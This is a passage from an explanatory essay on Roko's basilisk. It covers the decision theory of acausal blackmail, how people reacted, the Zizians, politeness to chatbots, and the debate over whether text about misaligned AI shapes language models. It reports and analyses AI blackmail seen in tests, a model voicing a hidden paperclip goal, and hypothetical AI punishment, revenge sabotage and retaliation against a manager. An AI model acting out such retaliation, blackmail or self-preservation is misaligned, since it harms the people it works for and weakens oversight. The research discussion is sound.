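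Roko's argument still needs more than cooperation between twins, because his AI must punish someone after seeing that it already exists and that she didn't help. The closest parallel is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see the million dollars in box B when it decides whether to take the extra $1,000 as well. An agent that would take both rarely sees the million, because the predictor usually foresees this and leaves box B empty. To do well, an agent has to follow the rule it would have wanted to adopt beforehand, even when breaking the rule now appears to gain it $1,000. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), a formal comparison of these theories, calls this property updatelessness.

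An updateless AI could carry out a punishment that no longer benefits it. But the same paper points out that updatelessness doesn't change what an agent does in the twin prisoner's dilemma, so an AI might cooperate with its copies and still see no point in punishing people for the past.

### Bluffing, and how well a person could tell

The AI would do best if the person believed the threat but the AI never carried it out. In the example, the AI earns 20 by bluffing and 19.3 by punishing. Yudkowsky compared this to tricking the other player in a prisoner's dilemma into cooperating and then defecting.

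The obvious reply is that Alice has read Bob's code and won't be afraid if she sees that he is bluffing, so he has to mean the threat. Suppose she guesses his real policy correctly with probability *r*, whichever policy he has. If Bob punishes, he gains 20*r* from her fear and loses 0.9 − 0.2*r* by carrying out the punishments. If he bluffs, he gains 20(1 − *r*), because she is afraid only when she guesses wrong. Punishing is the better policy once *r* is above about 52%.

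The prediction doesn't have to be very accurate, for the same reason that a mediocre predictor is good enough in Newcomb's problem, because the possible gain is large and the sacrifice is small. A defender of Roko could say that nobody has to simulate a superintelligence in full, only answer a single question about it slightly more reliably than a coin toss would.

A person in 2010 probably couldn't predict whether the AI would punish any better than a coin flip could. Someone who learned about the basilisk from Roko's post believes in the punishment because of what Roko wrote. She would have read the same words if the AI were bluffing, so she would expect punishment either way. To the AI, she is like a player who always cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma. A TDT agent gives such a player nothing in return, so the AI would accept her donation and not carry out the torture.

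To predict whether the AI would carry out its threat, a person would have to know how it reasons about her in particular. Knowing its goals doesn't help her much. A beginner at chess can predict that a champion will beat him, because the champion wants to win, but he can't predict the champion's moves. Similarly, an AI that wants to exist sooner might punish or bluff, and its better option depends on whether people like her can tell the difference. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. RationalWiki compares a person modelling a superintelligence to an ant modelling a human, and adds that the imagined AI would mostly be a product of the person's own fears.

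This is the strongest objection to Roko's argument, since it holds even if TDT is correct and the AI is willing to punish people. It would be weaker for two AIs that could inspect each other's code, and it might be weaker if people came to understand the designs of future AIs far better than Roko's readers did. Yudkowsky said he knew of further obstacles but was keeping them private in case the ones he had described turned out to have a flaw, so others can't assess them.

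### Refusing to pay

The table shows why Yudkowsky's advice to ignore acausal blackmail might work. An AI that punishes someone who never yields gains nothing and loses 0.9. If it knows she won't yield, it has no reason to threaten her.

Refusing to give in protects a person only if the AI can tell that she would refuse. If it can't tell people apart, it must choose one policy for everybody. In the example, punishing is worthwhile as long as more than about 4.5% of people give in, so a person who refuses could be punished because a small minority of others would not. RationalWiki answers that an AI that fails to predict her refusal hasn't modelled her well enough to make a deal with her, or to build a copy that counts as her. That is reasonable if the AI has to reconstruct her after her death, but an AI that arrives during her lifetime could punish her directly.

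The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a more ordinary case. Donald has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy is considering blackmailing him. If he refuses to pay and exposes her, his secret comes out as well. Suppose Donald loses 1 if he pays and 9 if his secret comes out, and Stormy blackmails him only if she predicts he will pay. If her predictions are right 99% of the time, Donald loses 0.09 on average if he always refuses and 0.99 if he always pays. If she is right only 80% of the time, he loses 1.8 by always refusing and 0.8 by always paying. Always refusing is the better policy only if she is right more than 90% of the time.

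Schwarz's deeper objection is that once the threat has arrived, it is irrational for Donald to refuse. He grants that Donald can be better off being the sort of person who refuses, and regards this as a familiar case in which it would be better to be irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that refusing is itself rational, because the blackmailer's choice depends on whether she predicts it. Their theory, functional decision theory, is closely related to TDT, and they say that agents who follow it resist extortion.

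In one of their main examples, a homeowner has heard a rumour of a termite infestation that would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor who never lies sends her a letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or there are termites and she won't pay. The letter makes paying look like proof that the house is safe, but paying has no effect on whether there are termites, so their agent refuses. The example shows how an agent can resist a predictor's trick, but this predictor doesn't cause the damage. The basilisk would cause the harm itself, which makes it closer to Stormy.

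A blackmailer might also commit in advance to punishing everyone who refuses, whatever the consequences for itself. Yudkowsky replies with a game in which two players must agree on how to split $10 or both get nothing. He thinks $5 each is fair. If the other player insists on $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that insisting brings in slightly less than $5 on average. The other player does no better by committing earlier. Yudkowsky expects that the right version of this reasoning covers all such cases, but he hasn't proved it. Occasionally losing $5 is also much easier to accept than a small chance of torture.

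### Whether a benevolent AI would do it

Roko's AI was supposed to carry out an improved version of humanity's wishes, and hardly anyone wants an AI that tortures people. Yudkowsky put about zero probability on a friendly AI torturing people for not helping it. He said he would build a different AI if he ever expected a design to behave that way. A commenter on Freethought Blogs similarly suggested that everybody commit to funding only AI that refuses to torture.

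Roko answered the first point by arguing that saving many lives could justify making a few donors suffer. But coherent extrapolated volition, the goal he was criticising, follows people's better-informed wishes rather than adding up harms and benefits, and those wishes presumably include a strong objection to torture. He would have had to show that people who knew more and thought better would come to accept it. In his second point, Yudkowsky concedes something to Roko, who also wanted a different AI.

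Most of the donors in 2010 might have died before the AI arrived, in which case it would have to punish simulated copies of them. RationalWiki notes that the information needed to make such copies may no longer exist. If it does exist, the AI could also bring back everyone else who died waiting for it, so the delay that justified the threat would have done much less harm. If the copies are poor, the AI would be torturing people other than the donors. The threat also works only if a donor cares about her copy as she cares about herself, which many LessWrong members did but many other people don't. These objections don't apply to a donor who is still alive when the AI arrives.

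Later versions of the basilisk drop the assumption that the AI is benevolent and suppose only that it wants to exist. This removes the contradiction, but it also removes any reason to want the AI. People who foresee a selfish torturer have every reason to stop anyone from building it, rather than help build it themselves.

### AIs with opposite demands

The threat works only if all these conditions hold. RationalWiki lists about a dozen, and if ten were independent and each had an even chance, the chance of all ten holding would be less than one in a thousand. In late 2010 Roko put the danger at something like 1 in 500. A frightened reader can reply that a terrible enough punishment is worth avoiding even if it is unlikely, which is how Pascal argued for believing in God.

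The traditional answer to Pascal is that there are many possible gods. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* notes that many religions promise eternal bliss to believers and eternal punishment to everyone else, so avoiding one hell may lead to another. Yudkowsky applied this to the basilisk in the original discussion, pointing out that one could just as reasonably imagine an AI that demands the opposite. Roth (2022) turned the idea into a short story in *Roko's Wager*, where the basilisk takes revenge on the people who helped create it because they brought it into a world of boredom and pain. According to RationalWiki, which cites a tweet, Roko said in 2020 that his argument fails for the same reason as Pascal's.

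Opposite threats cancel out only if they are equally likely. If an AI that punishes non-helpers has probability *p*, one that punishes helpers has probability *q*, and both inflict the same suffering *S*, then helping reduces a person's expected suffering by (*p* − *q*) × *S*. When *S* is enormous, even a tiny difference between *p* and *q* matters. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one* objects that AI "isn't pulled randomly out of mindspace". People build AIs for particular purposes, and an AI that is glad to exist seems more likely than one that resents it.

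This counts against exact cancellation, but it doesn't make the threat work. We would have to compare the number of AIs that would really spend resources punishing people for one reason with the number that would do so for the other, and nobody has a way to estimate either. An AI might also punish people who reward blackmailers, to discourage blackmail. RationalWiki suggests that the basilisk couldn't rule out being in a simulation run by a more powerful AI to see whether it would torture anyone.

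*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, another LessWrong post, tries to make the argument work without blackmail. It describes a person deciding whether to help create an observer who faces the same question and will suffer horribly if the answer is no. Since she may already be that observer, yes looks like the safe answer. Refusing blackmail doesn't help her, because nobody is bargaining with her. But the post only stipulates that "no" leads to suffering. One could as easily stipulate that "yes" does, which brings back the problem of opposite demands.

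According to Freethought Blogs, Pascal's wager is meant for everyone, but the basilisk threatens only people who know about it and accept its premises. Ignoring the basilisk is therefore a possible defence, whereas believers in hell do not think they can escape it by ignoring God.

### If people made the threat

Some of these objections are weaker if the punisher is human. A political movement could announce that after it wins, it will punish everyone who didn't help. People who expect it to win then have a reason to join early. They can hear the threat, know who is making it, and look at how the movement has treated its opponents so far. Its leaders may carry out the punishment out of anger, or to pressure the next group of people who are still undecided. Roko's AI would have no next group to pressure, because it can only be created once.

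People could also deliberately build an AI with the goal of punishing those who didn't help create it. Such an AI wouldn't need a theory to justify following through. The simulated hells in Banks's novel *Surface Detail* also work as a threat without such a theory, because the living know that they exist.

Such threats are possible, and some would work the way ordinary threats do, because whoever makes them does so openly and has a reputation for carrying them out. This doesn't support the claim that a person can fall under an AI's power by thinking about it. Outsiders can also respond as they would to an ordinary threat, by stopping the people responsible.

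### What decision theorists haven't settled

There is little academic writing on the basilisk itself. Beth Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* treats it as a form of religion, and philosophers have mostly argued about the decision theories behind it, which are unfinished. Yudkowsky's paper on TDT is about 120 pages long but puts off the formal presentation of the theory, and Freethought Blogs describes TDT as "more of an aspiration". Altair admits that there is no step-by-step method for deciding when two processes count as the same calculation. This question is central to the basilisk because the answer determines whether a worried donor's picture of an AI has any real connection to the AI.

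Functional decision theory hasn't won general acceptance either. *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, posted on LessWrong, reproduces a referee's report in which Schwarz says he recommended giving Yudkowsky and Soares another chance to make major revisions. The journal rejected their paper, which had already been through one round of review.

There is no generally accepted proof that an ideally rational agent is immune to blackmail, and no accepted account of when it would give in. Yudkowsky conceded in 2010 that his advice to ignore blackmailers still needed a formal proof. One comment on *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* suggests, as a practical test, writing a program that reasons its way into believing that a distant agent is blackmailing it, then checking the reasoning for mistakes.

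Researchers who work on threats between existing AI systems don't assume that refusal is always right. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), one experimental prompt tells a language model that giving in is sometimes rational. It instructs the model to always yield to highly effective threats and never to silly or empty ones, such as a protester's vow to stop watering his houseplants unless a manufacturer drops a product.

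## The view that the story acts on people

Most people who looked closely at Roko's argument rejected it, but a bad argument can still frighten people or change what they do. On one view, the basilisk matters only because of these effects on people. People have believed or half believed the story, dreaded it and laughed at it, and those reactions are real whether or not any machine learns from the text.

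### The basilisk as implicit religion

The anthropologist Beth Singler has developed this view furthest. *Don't Read This Post* (Singler, 2016) announced a conference paper on the basilisk, the first research from a project on AI and robotics at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion. Two years later, the paper became the journal article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*. Singler asks what the basilisk has in common with religious arguments and why it appeared in a community that looks down on religion. She doesn't debate whether the thought experiment is logical.

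Her answer relies on the concept of implicit religion, a term scholars use for commitments that take a religious form, although the people who hold them may not think of them as religious. For example, a researcher could ask what devoted football supporters hold sacred and what they think they owe the club, without claiming that any of them worships it.

Singler argues that the basilisk draws on older religious arguments, and her summary of the story shows the parallels. A superintelligence judges people by whether they helped it. It can punish even the dead, by building perfect simulations of them from the data they left behind, which gives the story a hell. Orbiter's *Sinners in the Hands of an Angry Artificial Intelligence* describes a matching heaven when it mentions people who expect a future computer simulation to bring everyone back as immortals. Roko's donors could save themselves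 by giving money, much as a Christian might hope for salvation through good works.

The closest parallel is the idea that knowing something can make a person guilty. In Singler's summary, just knowing that the AI might exist exposes a person to punishment, even after death. Christians have long argued about whether God condemns people who never had a chance to hear of him. If he doesn't, a missionary who tells them about him also puts them in danger. Roko's post had the same consequence, since people who had never heard of AI risk were safe until somebody told them.

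Singler concludes that expecting a superintelligence to be a being with purposes of its own can count as implicit religion. She sees a tension because the rationalists return to religious stories even though they say they want to perfect human reason and deride religion as its opposite. She also reads the episode as an example of how such forums draw a moral boundary between religious and secular thinking.

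In an interview for The Last Word on Nothing's *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?*, she said it was interesting that an "explicitly secular community is adopting religious categories, narratives and tropes". She also thought any religion founded on computing power would probably draw on utilitarianism, whose emphasis on numbers can leave out the messier parts of human experience.

Some people close to LessWrong noticed the resemblance too. One member, who arrived after the worst of the fuss, wrote that the basilisk supplied a "Rational Devil" to go with the superintelligent AI's "Rational Messiah", and found this silly and mildly off-putting. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* suggests reading the argument again with "God" in place of "artificial intelligence".

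The comparison fits the popular version of the story better than Roko's own. Singler describes the AI as something its believers consider inevitable. Roko thought people could and should refuse to build it, whereas nobody can choose whether God exists. The likeness also doesn't prove that anyone borrowed from religion, because people who imagine an all-powerful being that punishes those who fail it will arrive at something like judgement and hell on their own.

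A broader worry applies to both believers and critics who talk this way. Isbrücker (2024) suggests in *There's a Basilisk in the Bathwater* that people who focus on the most extreme good and bad futures may lose sight of larger facts about AI.

### How many people believed it

Rationalists usually reply that almost nobody believed in the basilisk, so this religion had no followers. Commenters on the original post broadly rejected the argument, according to LessWrong's wiki article *Roko's basilisk*. Gwern Branwen, a prolific member, wrote that "only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously". He found it funny that people who knew nobody with this fear confidently explained it to members who didn't have it.

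After Slate's 2014 article, someone on LessWrong asked what fraction of the site's members thought the risk was real. One member guessed that fewer than ten people believed in it, and that a somewhat larger but still small group avoided the subject just in case, because of how Yudkowsky had reacted. Another member thought LessWrong was unusual mainly in how far it would go to accommodate people who worried.

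The 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey, which 3,083 people answered, provides better figures. By then many members had moved to other blogs, and the survey was meant to reach them there. Its organiser included a section on the basilisk because one or two questions would have left too much room for speculation. Of those who answered, 73% knew what the thought experiment was.

The survey then asked whether Roko's argument was correct, and 1,469 people replied. Of these, 75 (5.1%) said yes, 339 (23.1%) said yes but thought that for other reasons its conclusions didn't apply, and 1,055 (71.8%) said no. So the rationalists are right that few people accepted the argument outright, although more than a quarter answered yes with or without that reservation.

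Even 5% surprised the organiser, who had expected a couple of percent at most. Roughly that many people will say yes to almost anything in a survey, and the organiser regretted not asking, as a check, whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus. Eight of the 75 also said they didn't know what the basilisk was. Only about half of the 75 thought such thought experiments were dangerous for reasons of decision theory, which would have to be the source of the danger if Roko was right.

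The survey also offers a rough test of whether belief in the argument led people to donate, which was supposed to spare them from punishment. People who accepted the argument were twice as likely as others to have donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the former Singularity Institute. But together they had given $6,601, about 5% of the total, which is no more than their share of the respondents. In Roko's scenario, the AI expects donors to give all their disposable income, but the most common donation among people who had ever worried about the basilisk was $10.

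Some critics had accused the institute of profiting from the story. The survey doesn't rule this out, since people who had worried about the basilisk were twice as likely to donate. The organiser suspected that these people worried about AI in general and donated for that reason. The answers can't show which explanation is right, and a single person lying about a large donation could have distorted the totals.

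Singler's argument depends less on these numbers than the reply implies. Many rationalists who dismiss the basilisk still expect a superintelligence, and her article is partly about that expectation. But the more her case relies on this wider belief, the less it shows about the effect of Roko's story.

### Reports of distress

People can reject an argument and still be frightened by it. RationalWiki reports that some people who knew LessWrong's ideas were seriously distressed by the basilisk even when they were fairly sure it was silly. Some posters tried to work out how to erase the evidence of their lives so that no future AI could reconstruct a copy of them to torture.

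According to the editor who started RationalWiki's article, the frightened readers who emailed the site also knew the idea was silly but kept obsessing over it. The emails stopped once the article was up. This suggests that the ban made the fear worse for some readers by leaving them alone with it, although the editor didn't say how many had emailed.

These emails don't contradict Gwern. He was talking about how many members took the basilisk seriously, and the people who wrote to RationalWiki already thought it was silly. He may also never have come across those people, since the ban stopped them from describing their fears on the site.

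Other reports grew as people repeated them. An article in the Observer mentioned a rumour that a reader had suffered a nervous breakdown, and Wikipedia at one time stated that Yudkowsky himself had spoken of several breakdowns. A former Wikipedia administrator checked the three sources cited for this and found that none supported it. The administrator thought all these reports probably began with Roko's sentence about one person at the institute who had nightmares. Yudkowsky did write in 2010 of psychological damage to some readers, but gave no number or details.

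The 2016 survey asked people directly whether they had felt any anxiety about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 who answered, 142 (8.8%) said yes, 189 (11.8%) chose "yes but only because I worry about everything", and 1,275 (79.4%) said no. Even a second of anxiety counted, so another question asked for the longest time people had spent worrying.

| Longest time spent worrying about the basilisk | People | Share |
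|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47.0% |
| A few seconds to an hour | 711 | 46.8% |
| One to three days | 68 | 4.5% |
| A week | 12 | 0.8% |
| A month or more | 13 | 0.9% |

More than half of the respondents gave some length of time here, even though only a fifth had reported any anxiety. Perhaps some counted time they had spent thinking about the problem without being anxious. Long periods of worry were rare. Of the 13 people in the last row, five had worried for more than a year. When they took the survey, 29 people (1.8%) said they were worrying about the basilisk, and another 60 said they were, but only because they worried about everything.

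People with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder were much more likely than others to have felt anxious about it. Autistic people were also more likely to have felt anxious, but by a smaller margin. The respondents chose to take the survey, and anyone badly upset by the subject might have left the community by 2016 or quit the survey on seeing the word "basilisk". We therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how common such distress is among everyone who has heard the story. But a few respondents did worry for a very long time, which supports Yudkowsky's concern about his readers, if not the way he handled it.

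A story can disturb somebody who doesn't believe it, as one LessWrong member described. This person had always considered the existence of hell ludicrously improbable. But after reading the description of hell in James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*, the member felt uneasy, and hell seemed slightly more likely, as if the novel had been evidence. Another member replied that people react this way to any compelling story, and that a plausible story usually contains too many details to be probable.

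### Ziz LaSota

The best-known person to have taken such ideas seriously is Ziz LaSota, a blogger in rationalist circles in the San Francisco Bay Area who gathered a small group of followers known as the Zizians. The New York Times reported in 2025 that she was preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. It quoted a blog post in which she says she came to believe that every hostile AI would join in torturing her until the universe ended unless she stopped trying to save the world.

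This is almost the reverse of what Roko described. His AI was benevolent and punished people who did too little to save the world, while LaSota feared hostile AIs that would punish her for trying to save it. A person could escape Roko's AI by giving more, but LaSota would have to give up to escape hers. Yudkowsky had argued that because an AI with the opposite demands is also possible, nobody has reason to obey either one. LaSota seems to have found the opposite demand frightening in its own right.

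She describes an earlier stage of this in her blog post *Net Negative*, which draws on what she calls old, frayed memories. At a 2016 workshop on AI safety strategy, someone asked about her experiences with basilisks. She replied that she had told two friends and a member of staff that she was "suffering from basilisks", but had refused to give them details even when they insisted. She refused again at the workshop because she thought the details could do more harm than good. She treated her fears as an information hazard, much as Yudkowsky had treated Roko's post. Because she withheld the details and wrote of basilisks in the plural, it is unclear how much Roko's idea contributed to her fears.

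LaSota also didn't give in to the threat, so an AI would have gained nothing by trying to control her through fear of torture. In a comment under the post, she writes that she would do the right thing even if she really suffered eternally for it, and adds, "If you would do evil in the depths of hell, you are evil."

Her group is now notorious for killings that authorities have linked to its members. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported in May that there had been six in recent years. One victim was a landlord in Vallejo, California, who had let members camp in box trucks on his property. Authorities also linked the group to the killing of a border patrol agent in Vermont in January 2025. Michelle Zajko, a member in custody in Maryland, denied any wrongdoing in a 20-page handwritten letter and portrayed herself and her friends as victims of a conspiracy.

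None of this reporting shows that the basilisk led anyone to kill. The New York Times thought that revenge and mental health problems explained the killings better than ideology did. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran the 2016 workshop, pointed to the much broader belief that AI will either bring utopia or kill everyone. She said that people who believe this are already part of the way towards the dynamics of a doomsday cult. But many people believe it and hurt nobody.

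Personal influence may have mattered more than any one idea. Al-Sibai's *AI Safety Advocate Linked to Multiple Murders* quotes a comment that some of the movement's stranger members had turned out to be disturbed "in a contagious way among the susceptible". If that is right, LaSota's case is better evidence of how a small, isolated group can form around one person than of what happens to people who read Roko's post.

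### Saying please to a chatbot

Far more people have encountered a milder version of the basilisk idea. They say "please" and "thank you" to a chatbot and explain that they want to be on its good side when the robots take over.

People who build AI make the same joke. In April 2025 a user of X wondered how much OpenAI had spent on electricity because people were polite to its models. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, replied that it was tens of millions of dollars well spent, and added, "you never know". Yudkowsky's joke about superintelligences that condemn people to an eternity of forum posts is similar. A LessWrong member also jokingly proposed treating fear of the basilisk by shouting insults at every supernatural or superintelligent being one can think of, on the grounds that the patient will feel saner if nothing happens and any surviving friends will have extremely valuable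 data if something does.

In December 2024 the publisher Future surveyed 510 people in the United States and 518 in Britain about their manners. According to TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, 67% of the American AI users and 71% of the British AI users were polite to AI. Among the polite Americans, 82% said they were polite because it was nice, and the other 18% said they were guarding against a robot uprising. Among the polite Britons, 17% gave the uprising as their reason.

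TechRadar's headline figure is that 12% of people who use AI are polite to it for fear of an uprising. Only about half of those surveyed used AI, so the figure represents around 60 people. The percentages for the two reported reasons, being nice and fearing the robots, add up to 100%, which suggests that the survey offered no others. Someone who was polite in the hope of getting better answers would have had to choose one of these, and may have picked fear as a joke.

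Future's own publications disagree about what these people meant. *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants*, in Tom's Guide, calls the fear tongue-in-cheek and notes that the figure had fallen from 18% in the previous poll. TechRadar's AI writer, John-Anthony Disotto, instead suspected that many people are "subconsciously scared of what the future holds".

The figure was much higher for a question that didn't mention a robot uprising. In Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI*, a survey of 2,000 people, 39% thought that our past behaviour towards AI would one day matter in some way. This could mean punishment, but it could also mean that an assistant will remember rude customers, or that companies will use their records of what people said.

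Those records make the worry about manners more plausible than Roko's scenario in one respect. Chatbots already exist, and a later AI could read old conversations instead of working out what somebody would have done. The worry doesn't depend on timeless decision theory, and people who have never heard of the danger are no safer than anyone else. But the AI would still have to care about rudeness, and the joke gives no reason why it would.

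Politeness is also very weak evidence of belief, because typing "please" takes half a second, whereas Roko's donor had to hand over all her spare money. Someone who thinks there is one chance in a million of a vengeful AI might reasonably type it, as might someone who enjoys the joke or says "please" to everybody. To understand the joke, people only have to recognise the idea of an AI that bears a grudge, and by 2025 Altman could rely on his readers to recognise it from three words.

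Rudeness is better evidence, since anyone who seriously expected revenge would try not to be rude. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* describes a survey by Tidio, a company that sells chatbots, in which most people admitted to swearing at one. They often thanked it in the same conversation.

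## Two views of its effect on language models

Developers train language models on much the same stories, jokes and warnings that taught people to imagine a vengeful AI. Some researchers think a model learns what an AI is like from this material and behaves accordingly. Others think a story like the basilisk is too small a part of the trillions of words in the training data to have much effect, and that the developer's work after pretraining determines how an assistant behaves.

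### Learning what an AI is like

An AI is misaligned when its goals or conduct depart from what its developers intended. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that training models on text about badly behaved AIs makes them behave worse. Alex Turner (2025), writing as TurnTrout in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, gives the example of a blog post predicting that powerful models will probably have bad goals. He argues that a model that learns to predict this post becomes more likely to adopt bad goals itself. He wanted to avoid the "dark irony" of people creating evil AI because they had worried that AI would be evil.

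Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wanted somebody to test this hypothesis. He proposed building a dataset to measure existing models, comparing remedies on small models, and then having a large company try the best remedies. He told Transformer, for its article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the hypothesis was still "pretty hypothetical".

*The void*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025), offers an explanation for why a model would apply a description of AIs in general to its own conduct. Developers created the assistant by starting with a character they had barely described, and the model filled in the rest, partly from what people say about language models. A commenter on the essay compares this to writing dialogue for an alien called a xyzzy. The writer knows the alien's planet, its climate and some typical remarks, but not how a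 xyzzy reacts to teasing or why it talks to humans, so the writer makes something up and builds on it.

One reply under *the void* warns developers against having the assistant think of itself as a next-token predictor. A character whose only trait is predicting what it will say has nothing to base its answers on, so the model is more likely to fall back on what other people have written about AIs.

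*The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) at Anthropic, gives a more general account. It describes post-training as selecting and refining one of the personas that a model learned in pretraining. Each training answer is evidence about what sort of character would give it. Someone who adds security holes to code when nobody asked for them is probably careless or malicious, so rewarding a model for doing this makes the assistant more like such a person in other conversations too.

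Early in post-training, a model learns that the assistant is an AI. Marks and colleagues infer that it will draw on pretraining text about how AIs behave, including stories about the Terminator and HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. As evidence, they report that when someone began Claude Opus 4's answer with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that takes over the world to make paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this goal.

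The opening words already mentioned the assistant's secret goal, so the model only had to choose what that goal was. But Marks and colleagues also report that assistants early in post-training sometimes say they want to take over the world to make paperclips.

The philosopher Holly Lewis saw something similar on a smaller scale. In July 2024 she made a character on Butterflies, a social media app for bots, and designed it to apply existentialism to itself. Lewis (2026) recalls in *Autoreflection* that it posted pictures of a brooding metal humanoid in a beret. Within hours it was playing a malevolent AI that wanted to destroy cities with drones, although it couldn't write a working "hello world" program. This is one anecdote about a bot on an entertainment app, whose developers may have wanted dramatic characters.

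The process may also repeat from one generation of models to the next. Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, describes a loop in which people tell stories about AI, the stories become training data, and the data shapes how later systems behave. It estimates that one to ten people work on the subject full time. In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, the writer janus argues that records of earlier chatbots influence new models more than any particular discussion of AI risk does, because the records show a model what similar assistants have done.

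### What the basilisk might add

If this account is right, the basilisk story could influence language models because its main character is an AI, like the assistant, and because many retellings present it as a forecast. Unlike a novel's villain, the basilisk is supposed to be whatever superintelligence people eventually build, so a very capable model might fit the description.

Even the sceptical *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, from the AI Futures Project, concedes that a forecast could have some effect. It says that if AI 2027, the project's detailed scenario in which AI gets out of control, proved eerily accurate, an AI might identify with the AI in it rather than with R2-D2 or the Terminator, though the project doesn't expect to be that accurate. It also reports one expert's view that texts about a specific, named model are more dangerous, because a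 later model might take itself to be that one. Roko's post describes a kind of AI without naming a model.

The basilisk also has a moral reason for what it does. Post-training is meant to give the assistant a kind and conscientious character. A benevolent machine that reluctantly punishes a few people to save many others fits that character a little better than the Terminator does. If models do take on roles from their training data, a role with a moral excuse might survive post-training more easily.

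Marks and colleagues describe another way a model could come to retaliate. Since the assistant resembles a human character, the model may portray it as resenting people who have mistreated it, for instance by forcing it to do menial work. The assistant might then sabotage its developer out of revenge. They base this on how people behave, so it doesn't require stories about vengeful AIs. The basilisk would add a motive that doesn't depend on resentment.

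Max H, a LessWrong member commenting on Turner's essay, objected to describing misaligned AIs as evil. He thought an AI that wiped out humanity to avoid being shut down would be a tragedy, but that calling it evil would be unfair unless it was "specifically spiteful or punitive". The basilisk is punitive because it harms people for what they failed to do, while most warnings about AI describe a machine that harms people because they are in its way.

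Suppose a language model is working as an agent on a project, and a manager writes that she is withdrawing her support. If the model's training data included many passages in which an AI punishes people who withheld their help, retaliation might become a slightly more probable continuation. This could happen even if every objection to Roko's argument is correct, because the model wouldn't need to accept timeless decision theory or work out whether punishing the manager would achieve anything.

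### Hyperstition

People in this debate often use the word "hyperstition" for an idea that helps to bring about what it describes. The philosopher Nick Land coined it in 1995 by combining "hyper" and "superstition", and contrasted it with superstition, which he considered merely false belief. A common example of a hyperstition is the price of Bitcoin, which depends largely on what people expect it to be.

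Writers have put the basilisk on the same list because the story gives people a motive to make it come true. If enough people feared the future AI and paid for its development, their belief would bring it about. Land also described a hyperstition as working like a "time-travelling device", and the basilisk fits that description because it influences people before it exists. The small donations in the 2016 survey suggest that the story has so far done little to bring such an AI about.

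In the debate about language models, "hyperstition" has a narrower meaning. Simon Lermen's *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* (2026) defines it as the claim that text about misaligned AI in the pretraining data causes misalignment. Nobody has to believe the text or act on it, because the model learns from it directly. When people act on the story, they bring the AI into existence, whereas training on it would change an AI that somebody was building anyway, making it more inclined to punish.

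In 2010, Yudkowsky warned about what Roko's post might lead superintelligences to do. He was thinking of a machine that reasons about how its victims think, not of a model trained on LessWrong's archives, though his warning sounds like an early version of the same worry.

In 2026 Anthropic wrote that the blackmail it had seen from its models in tests originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested in a January essay that science fiction about AI rebellions might lead models to rebel. Lermen, who quotes both statements, thinks the company was too confident, because a model could have learned blackmail from stories about people, such as disgruntled employees, and acted like them when a test put it in a similar position. He also finds the theory suspiciously convenient for an AI company, because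 many people took it to mean that science fiction writers and critics of AI were to blame.

Few of the researchers want those writers to stop. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, asked Turner to add a prominent statement that people should remain free to discuss how AIs might go wrong. Turner first dismissed this as too much defensive writing, but later added a warning headed "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations". He also doubted that self-censorship could remove enough text to matter. Lermen argues that a company that trains a dangerous model on Terminator stories is responsible for the result, since most of the writers had no idea anyone would use their work this way. LessWrong's moderators deleted what people wrote about the basilisk, but an AI company can leave such text online and keep it out of the training data.

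### Why it might make almost no difference

AI Futures Project had a stake in the question, because critics had said that publishing AI 2027, its story about an AI takeover, might help to cause one. In reply, it calls any single story "a drop in the ocean", because the training data already contains thousands of stories about good AIs, thousands about bad ones, and millions about good and bad people. This argument applies even more clearly to the basilisk, which is one of many ideas that people have written about AI.

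Also, some pages about the basilisk don't show an AI punishing anyone. The Conversation explains the idea as a thought experiment, and West Coast Stat Views quotes a writer who says he wishes he were kidding. A model trained to predict such pages learns that people explain the basilisk, argue about it and laugh at it. It might also learn that an AI that made such a threat would look ridiculous.

Rare text can still influence a conversation when the user steers towards its subject. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) examines two long exchanges, one of them 43,000 words, between Shanahan, a computer scientist, and the model Claude 3 Opus. Shanahan and Singler, the anthropologist who studied the basilisk as implicit religion, traced the model's imagery to scriptures, science fiction, niche intellectual movements and little-known online communities.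 Shanahan had steered the model towards such subjects with prompts designed to get around its restrictions. The exchanges therefore show that a model can draw on obscure material when prompted, but not whether that material has any effect otherwise.

The sceptics mainly point to the effect of post-training. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, thought nostalgebraist badly underestimated how strongly post-training changes a model, though he agreed with most of the essay. He imagined a model with only two possible personas, one good and one bad. He guessed that more discussion of misaligned AI in the pretraining data might shift the balance between them by "a couple bits or so", while post-training would shift it by many orders of magnitude.

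A bit here is a factor of two, so a couple of bits multiply the odds of the bad persona by four. Treating post-training as evidence about which persona is answering gives

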